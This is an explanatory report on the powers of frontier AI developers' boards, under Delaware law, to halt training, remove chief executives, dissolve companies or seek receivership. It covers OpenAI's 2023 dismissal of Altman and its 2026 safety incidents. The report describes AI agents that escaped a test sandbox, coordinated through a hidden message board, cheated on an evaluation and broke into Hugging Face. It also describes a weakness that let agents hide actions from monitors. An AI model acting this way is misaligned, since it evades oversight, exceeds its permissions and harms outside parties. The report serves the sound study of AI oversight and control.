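# Removal, shutdown and receivership: what the board of a frontier AI developer can do in a safety crisis

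## Who controls a frontier AI developer and what its board can do

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's statute, SB 53, sets the threshold at roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the company that made it.

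Suppose a frontier AI developer has seven directors. Over a weekend, its safety researchers show them evidence that the model in training could kill a very large number of people, and four of the seven believe it. The company is solvent and has broken no law, and investors value it at $1 trillion. What can those four directors lawfully do on Monday?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. A threat of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, is called an existential risk. Directors face a safety problem even if they don't share his estimate, because in July 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

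Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can stop an AI system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A board's powers are institutional, and a board's decision to stop a system is effective only if someone has technical control of it.

### Stockholders, directors and officers

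In a Delaware company, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the officers, and the officers run its daily operations. Under Section 141 of the state's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Directors and Officers*), the board manages the company's business or directs its management, unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. A majority of the directors must be present for a vote, and a majority of those present decides, unless the charter or bylaws require more. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can pass a motion.

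They can also meet by telephone, so a meeting on Monday morning is realistic. The four worried directors cannot settle the matter among themselves by e-mail, because a decision without a meeting needs the written consent of every director. A board that expects a crisis can prepare by giving its powers to a committee, even a committee of one, though no committee can change the bylaws or put a dissolution to the stockholders.

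The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, hold their posts. Officers direct the staff and the computers day to day, and directors get most of what they know about a model from them. Directors who doubt management can commission a separate evaluation and base their decision on it. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care.

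Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause, so they can undo a safety decision by replacing the directors who made it. Under the statute, however, if the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. Founders who want to protect the company's mission from investor pressure can place such shares with a nonprofit parent, which is a charity that controls the company, or with a mission trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and must serve a stated purpose. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director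 of the operating company.

### Care, loyalty and the deference of judges

Directors owe their company two main fiduciary duties, care and loyalty (Harvard's Center for Ethics, *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*). The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith in the company's interests rather than their own.

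Under the business judgment rule, a court does not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A stockholder who sues over a board's decision to halt a model therefore has to challenge how the directors reached it, and the judge will not hold a trial on whether the model was dangerous. Section 102(b)(7) of the corporation law also allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and many charters do.

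Under Delaware's oversight doctrine, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore red flags. A 2019 ruling, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, made the doctrine more demanding for risks that are "mission-critical" to a company. Stanford Law School considers the safety and controllability of self-improving AI plausibly mission-critical, but no court has yet agreed. Plaintiffs must also plead bad faith with specific facts, which stockholders of the software firm SolarWinds failed to do after hackers used its updates to reach federal agencies. The doctrine therefore gives directors a reason to find out about dangers, but it would probably not make them liable if they heard a warning, discussed it properly and lawfully carried on.

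### Whether directors may give up the company's value for safety

What a board can do depends on whom its directors serve. In an ordinary corporation, they serve the stockholders. Business Law Today's *The Nature of Fiduciary Duties Owed to Limited Life Corporations* (2023), discussing the Delaware case *Trados*, describes the directors' duty to maximise the company's long-term value as a foundation of state law. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta stockholder argued that because most investors own a slice of the whole economy, directors must not damage the economy for the sake of one firm's profit. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the claim. He reasoned that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular firm, and that lawmakers can address the harm a company does to others, for example by banning or taxing a factory's pollution.

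An ordinary board can still halt a dangerous model if it believes that lawsuits, regulators or departing customers would cost stockholders more than the halt. But a calculation that counts only stockholders' money, and not the deaths of everyone else, can favor continuing even at the risk of extinction. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its directors see a 10% chance that continuing destroys everything, while stopping would cut its value to $200 billion. Financially, continuing is worth $900 billion in expectation, compared with $200 billion for stopping.

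The business judgment rule would protect many boards that stopped anyway. *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that scholars regard special corporate forms as nearly redundant for this reason. Directors get into trouble when they openly put another goal ahead of stockholder value. In 2010 the Court of Chancery (Delaware's business court) struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's founders had used to keep eBay, a minority stockholder, from commercialising the site. As the investment firm Variant's *AI Governance* recounts, the court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot protect a "culture" at stockholders' expense. Directors who record in their minutes that they are giving up most of the company's value for humanity's sake risk the same ruling. Under current case law, an ordinary board may accept very large losses for a reason that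 it honestly ties to stockholder value, but it may not openly sacrifice that value to save strangers' lives. As Laster points out, founders can write a different duty into the charter if they do so in time.

Section 362, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, defines a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Those people surely include anyone a model might kill. Under section 365(b), a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself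 make a director conflicted for this purpose, unless the same holding would create a conflict in an ordinary corporation.

The first court ruling on the duties of PBC directors came on 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, was running out of cash. It took a rescue loan that the lenders could convert into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in its last funding round. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee of directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal.

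Under the *Revlon* rule, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this rule cannot govern directors who must by statute balance several interests. He dismissed the case under section 365(b) because the plaintiffs had attacked only the financial search and had never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, add that Cook read the phrase about sound judgment as a test for corporate waste, roughly a giveaway that no sensible person could defend.

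The ruling is encouraging for a board that wants to stop, but it does not settle the question. It comes from a trial court and concerned a company that was trying to survive, and Cook left open whether judges might review a sale of control more strictly. No court has yet judged PBC directors who deliberately destroyed most of a healthy company's value. A stockholder would argue that leaving investors with almost nothing does not balance the interests. But section 365(b) does not prescribe how much weight each interest must get, and a halt that averts a credible threat of mass death is hard to call waste. PBC directors can therefore probably sacrifice that value lawfully if their records show that they weighed the stockholders' loss as well as the danger. A board that studied only the danger would give plaintiffs the argument that was missing in *Drakes Landing*.

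The same protection applies to a board that weighs the danger and carries on. Section 365(b) gives outsiders no claim against the directors, so the people at risk cannot sue. Stockholders can sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests, but under section 367 they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private developer worth $1 trillion, 2% comes to $20 billion. If the same company were listed, the threshold would be $2 million. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which makes it easier for stockholders to challenge its board, whether the board is reckless or cautious. Stockholders can also vote to abandon PBC status, and Cooley notes that Delaware has not required a supermajority for this since 2020.

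Charities have no stockholders to compensate. Their directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and typically only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. If the purpose is AI that benefits humanity, money matters only as a means to it, so directors who conclude that the work threatens humanity may give up all of the company's value, and arguably must. The operating agreement of OpenAI's former for-profit arm placed the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Critics fear that a public benefit corporation would not have to keep that priority, as Frazier (2025) reports in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*.

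Yet a charity that controls a developer acts mainly through the directors it appoints to the company, and on the company's board those directors must balance interests as a PBC requires. The same people often sit on both boards, as many directors of the OpenAI Foundation do. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Charity directors may also sincerely believe that humanity is safer with their company at the frontier than without it, and if so, the same duty to the mission leads them to continue.

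Trustees of a mission trust also serve a purpose rather than beneficiaries. Because no beneficiary can sue them, the trust's founder must name someone to enforce its terms, or a court will. The trustees' power is to choose the company's directors. As directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), those directors still owe the company a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it materially affects, and its stated public benefit.

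### Four ways to intervene

The four directors have these courses in front of them on Monday, from the mildest to the most drastic.

1. They can halt a model or a training run, which means ordering the officers to stop the training, withdraw the model from customers or keep it unreleased. Corporation law requires no stockholder vote for this, and a later board majority can reverse it just as quickly.

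2. They can remove the leaders, by dismissing the chief executive or other officers and appointing replacements. A dismissed chief executive who is also a director keeps the board seat, because in a stock corporation the power to remove directors belongs to the stockholders.

3. They can propose to dissolve the company, which ends its legal existence as a business and begins a wind-down of three years or longer in which it pays claims and disposes of its assets. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* a majority of the whole board and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve, whereas a charity without voting members can dissolve by a vote of its governing body alone.

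4. They can seek an outside administrator: a receiver, who takes control of a company's property and may run, sell or liquidate it, or a custodian, who FindLaw's *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* shows must normally keep the business going. The Court of Chancery appoints a receiver when a creditor or stockholder of an insolvent company applies, under the Delaware Code's *Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees*, and a custodian chiefly when a stockholder shows deadlock, so a solvent company whose board can still muster a majority generally qualifies for neither. After a dissolution the door is wider, since any director may then ask the court for a receiver.

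## Detecting a danger and halting a model or a training run

Directors can halt a model only after someone tells them it is dangerous, and the people who notice first usually work several ranks below them. An engineer or an automated monitor detects odd behaviour, and a responder on call judges whether it matters. If it does, the responder tells the heads of safety and security, who tell the chief executive, who tells the board. At each step someone can decide, rightly or wrongly, not to pass the report on.

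In its technical report on the events of July 2026, OpenAI describes two bodies near the top of this route. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate, and advises management. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the summer of 2026, a warning began moving up this route but, as far as outsiders can tell, stopped well before it reached the SSC.

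### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It tested agents, which are models with tools to act on a computer, in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no open path to the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to message one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

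OpenAI's own dates give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents post the first message on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems | – |
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert. Responders link the activity to the hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | 32 |
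| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an internal service has been under the agents' control, and open a security incident | 8 |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume | 2 |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins. It lasts until 13 July | 4 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved | 9 |

The discovery came 69 days after the first message, and the attack began 14 days after on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

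The people who saw the early signs treated the episode as a security flaw and repaired it. On 5 July responders took the damaged service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, then rebuilt the service with the known weak points blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were talking to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

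The earliest public sign of the SSC's involvement dates from 24 July, when an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight (Fortune, 2026). So the committee knew about the incident within four days of its discovery. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee had already heard about the escapes in May or the takeover of the internal service in early July, and Not For Private Gain has called on the company to disclose this.

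According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two research organisations that analysed the agents' behaviour, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period began ten days after the decision not to stop the evaluation, so they were not asked to examine it.

OpenAI has since changed the lowest step of the route. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that now watch agents during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) described this as an automatic pause, though in late August OpenAI was still building the part that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

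OpenAI claims that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is plenty of time for an engineer with the authority to stop a run, but barely enough to brief and assemble a board. A board that wants fast halts therefore has to delegate that authority in advance and back an engineer who stops an expensive run over a false alarm.

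### What the law expects directors to have noticed

Under the *Caremark* doctrine, directors must have a working reporting system and respond to red flags. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead by stockholders of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received bad test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report such results to it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a suit by Boeing stockholders go ahead after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX. Boeing's board had no aircraft safety committee, and the stockholders alleged that after the first crash it accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers also owe a duty of oversight and must report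 red flags upward.

All of these rulings let a suit proceed without finding anyone liable, but they are still useful for assessing the events of July. OpenAI's directors look better than Blue Bell's, because the Foundation had a safety committee and the company had monitors and responders on call. A stockholder would have a stronger argument that the system left out the riskiest work. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The claim would probably still fail, because a plaintiff must show that directors acted in bad faith, and a poorly designed system is not enough to show that.

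The duty to respond helps a plaintiff even less, because directors can't ignore a red flag they don't know about. If the alert of 27 June never got past the on-call staff, no director breached a duty by failing to act on it. The doctrine has the uncomfortable effect of protecting directors when warnings don't reach them, unless someone proves that they knowingly left the reporting channel blocked.

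The directors lost that protection on 20 July. They knew then, or soon learned, that agents could escape and that staff had underrated the signs. If a later escape had caused serious harm, a stockholder could have cited what happened in July as the red flag. A research model reached the internet again in September, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. A court would want to see that kind of response in the minutes.

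### Who can order a halt at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. Stokel-Walker explains that under this policy the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides. The SSC has authority over that decision. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California's attorney general, which set conditions for the company's October 2025 restructuring, allows the committee to require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

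The restructuring agreements also require the directors of OpenAI's operating company, when deciding safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Other PBC directors must balance this kind of mission against other interests. A director who votes to halt a model for safety reasons therefore need not show that they weighed the stockholders' loss. The reach of this rule depends on what counts as a safety issue, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

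The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information or data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

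This is the best public evidence that a safety committee at a frontier developer can delay a product, but it is thin. Kolter spoke of requests, and nobody has disclosed which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. A delay that management accepts without complaint is also weak evidence of what would happen if management refused.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a test for a developer's claim that someone can stop its systems. The developer should name the person who decides, give the date the arrangement took effect, publish a number that outsiders can measure, and show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. They call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They would accept a company's admission that it has not yet stopped anything, and they warn against treating the number of stops as a score.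 They care more about how often a decision changed after someone challenged it.

Kolter's testimony passes part of this test. It gives a number, and the reviews that were delayed because the committee wanted more data are close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues most want to count. But it gives no dates, and no outsider is known to have checked the cases. Anthropic is further from passing. Its prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board.

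### Whether the power covers training and internal use

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out much of the July attack, so a power to block releases would not have applied to that model.

The published wording leaves it unclear whether the SSC can halt a training run. The SSC oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development surely includes training. But where the MOU spells out the power to halt, that power concerns the release of models. Not For Private Gain also describes a broader right to approve the company's actions relating to safety and security. Deciding to train a model that might escape its sandbox is plainly such an action, so on a natural reading the SSC could refuse it. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, however, the SSC's power over training is still a claim, because neither the contract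 nor the nonprofit board's resolution defining the committee's authority is public, and the SSC is not known to have stopped a training run.

OpenAI's own policies do not close the gap. The Preparedness Framework covers models that the company uses internally, and commits it to stop further development of any model that reaches Critical, the framework's highest level of risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. It deals largely with models that outsiders can use. A breach of it exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, but it does not include the commitment to stop development.

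If management denied that the SSC could halt training, the operating company's board could order the halt itself, and the Foundation could replace directors who refused. The overlap between the two boards threatens the Foundation's independence, as critics say, but it would save time in an emergency, because a majority of the Foundation's board that wanted a halt would probably have the votes on the company's board too.

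### Carrying out the order

A halt also takes engineering work, and the board depends on staff to do it. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the hacking evaluations. By 23 July its teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and had locked down the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model at issue and models derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down one more version from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed. Management was cooperative and under intense public scrutiny, and it still needed nine days to stop every copy. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task.

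In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list measures that a developer can take when customers are already using a model. The developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone can call the model, filter its outputs, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. They advised developers to decide beforehand what would trigger these measures and who has the authority to act, and to arrange fallbacks for customers such as emergency services. None of these measures works for a model whose weights the company has published.

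Directors who plan to rely on a halt could have staff rehearse it. The SSC could, without notice, order staff to stop a small training run while an outside evaluator is present, and time how long the last copy takes to stop. This test would satisfy Rosenbacke and colleagues and show whether staff accept the committee's authority to give such an order.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI stopped frontier work at least twice more after the July shutdowns. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold, as were many experiments with Astra that did not yet meet new security rules. The chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "always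 said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The largest run restarted on 28 August.

By then OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the limits described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but instead improvised safeguards for Astra after it had reached that level. The objection seems fair, because if a company writes a rule only after meeting the danger, directors have nothing to hold management to when the decision is made. OpenAI has since moved towards firmer rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety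 documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The September pause was wider. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, which puts the start at 20 September. It did not announce the restart until 23 October. In the meantime, it had teams of agents attack its own sandboxes. They found several new ways out, which OpenAI says it repaired.

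Outsiders cannot yet confirm that the repairs were sufficient. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

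Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic also stopped some work after finding that its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Fortune, it has also built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

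OpenAI announced the August pause without mentioning its board or the SSC, and press accounts of the September pause mention only the company. Management most likely made both decisions, perhaps after consulting directors. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop training for days or weeks and then resume. They are weak evidence of whether a board could stop training against the chief executive's wishes, or with no date for resuming, when the costs would be far greater.

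### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

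The reason is competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues state the general argument that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Anthropic's later conduct fits that reasoning fairly well. In June it called for a global pause in AI development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), which would also bind its rivals. In mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, but it then disclosed that it had paused some training environments.

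A company can withdraw a pledge to pause and still pause, but management's goodwill does not replace the pledge's value to directors. If a policy obliges the company to stop when safeguards are inadequate, a director has to prove only that they are inadequate. Under the new version, the director must also show that the company is well ahead of its rivals. Evidence about rivals comes mostly from management and is often poor. In a close race it will seldom show a comfortable lead, so the new condition is likely to go unmet when a board would most want to invoke the policy.

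### Whether part-time directors can oversee this work

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC can do its job. The committee's members are all part-time directors. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to run its grants. The nonprofit also had not appointed a chief executive as of September. The restructuring agreements require the company to provide the resources and staff the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, so the committee could presumably ask for staff.

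OpenAI's most visible answer is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at the company from 2017 to 2021 and joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He attends the operating company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Because he has no seat on the company's board, he also appears to meet the agreements' requirement that OpenAI add a second director who serves only the nonprofit within a year of the restructuring.

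Christiano does not simply defer to management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these estimates are subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the SSC, the board and the leadership took the problem.

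On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to investigate, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions and whether anyone would be able to tell. The July incident began in this area. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

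The July incident supports the critics only in part. An on-call responder made the decision of 27 June, and more committee staff would not have put a director on that shift. But staff could have asked, months earlier, why the monitors did not cover hacking evaluations, and insisted that any agent's escape from a sandbox be reported to the committee within a day. An expert director can ask such questions too, but somebody has to read the logs between meetings, and appointing one director does not provide that person. On this point the critics are right, unless the SSC has help that OpenAI has not disclosed.

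Part-time directors are better placed to decide when work may start again. Before each of the restarts on 7 July, 28 August and 1 October, a run was idle and there was time to read a report and question the people who wrote it. If a committee had demanded on 7 July to know what the agents had been doing, it might have learned about the message board four days before the attack. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause activity after an incident and who must approve its resumption. The SSC could claim the power to approve resumption.

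## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

Directors who want to stop work that the chief executive wants to continue may have to replace the chief executive first. On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had been reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had lost their seats.

In November 2023, OpenAI was a charity that controlled a for-profit company. The charity's directors governed both and chose their own successors, so no investor could vote them out. Much of the evidence about the week of the dismissal comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which Musk lost, as Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class* recounts. Lawyers questioned most of the participants under oath, and the court unsealed many of their messages.

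### How a majority formed

Altman was one of the board's six members. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was also a member. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

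Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which covers part of his sworn testimony of October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened when several directors left in quick succession, leaving him and the three independent directors with four of the six votes.

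The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman.

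The majority might not have lasted, because two new directors friendly to Altman would have been enough for a four-four tie. The directors had been arguing for months about whom to add to the board. According to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), they had considered four AI safety experts, including Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead, and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock.

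### From Thursday's signatures to Wednesday's return

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive.

The directors announced the decision on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the board's work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. The statement gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The Information, reported that three senior researchers were leaving too, among them Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI.

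By Saturday the directors seemed to be wavering. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites press reports that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard the two men were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, and two of them have given conflicting accounts. Sutskever testified that under the proposal Anthropic would have merged with OpenAI and taken over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it and recalled that the other directors were far more supportive, especially Toner. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call at which Anthropic was enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.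 Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly accepted that the call took place, as Sutskever does, but said that she had not brought it about and that he was wrong to remember the others as supporting a merger.

On Sunday the board said it stood firmly by its decision. It replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, and she returned to her old post. Between that evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. In one, she confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman, which means she had tried to undo the board's decision while serving as its interim chief executive.

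On Monday the 20th, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab at the company. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, wrote that morning that the two men "now work for Microsoft". OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both and then resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees on the first day, and Field gives more than 750 within days. OpenAI must have had more than 700 employees, but on either count nearly all of them signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after he and the other directors announced the dismissal.

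Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and on Wednesday the 22nd Altman and Brockman returned as chief executive and president. Neither got a board seat at first, though Altman regained his later. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. The employees had asked for Taylor by name.

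### Why the directors gave way

The directors never lost a vote. After Altman and Brockman left the board, it had four members, and the three independents still held a majority when Sutskever changed sides. They could have kept Shear in office and let the staff leave, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no employees.

Many employees stood to lose a fortune if the company collapsed. OpenAI had been preparing to let investors buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. While Microsoft was discussing hiring the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares, Heath reports. Spread over 700 people, $25 billion comes to about $35 million each, though the actual holdings were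 surely very unequal.

Some employees may have signed for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety, according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms. Sutskever had about $4 billion in shares, but he testified that losing them did not worry him and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". He still has a financial interest in the company and believes it is probably paying his legal fees, so his testimony is not disinterested. The mixture of motives made little difference to the directors, because employees who cared about the mission and those who cared about their shares were demanding the same thing.

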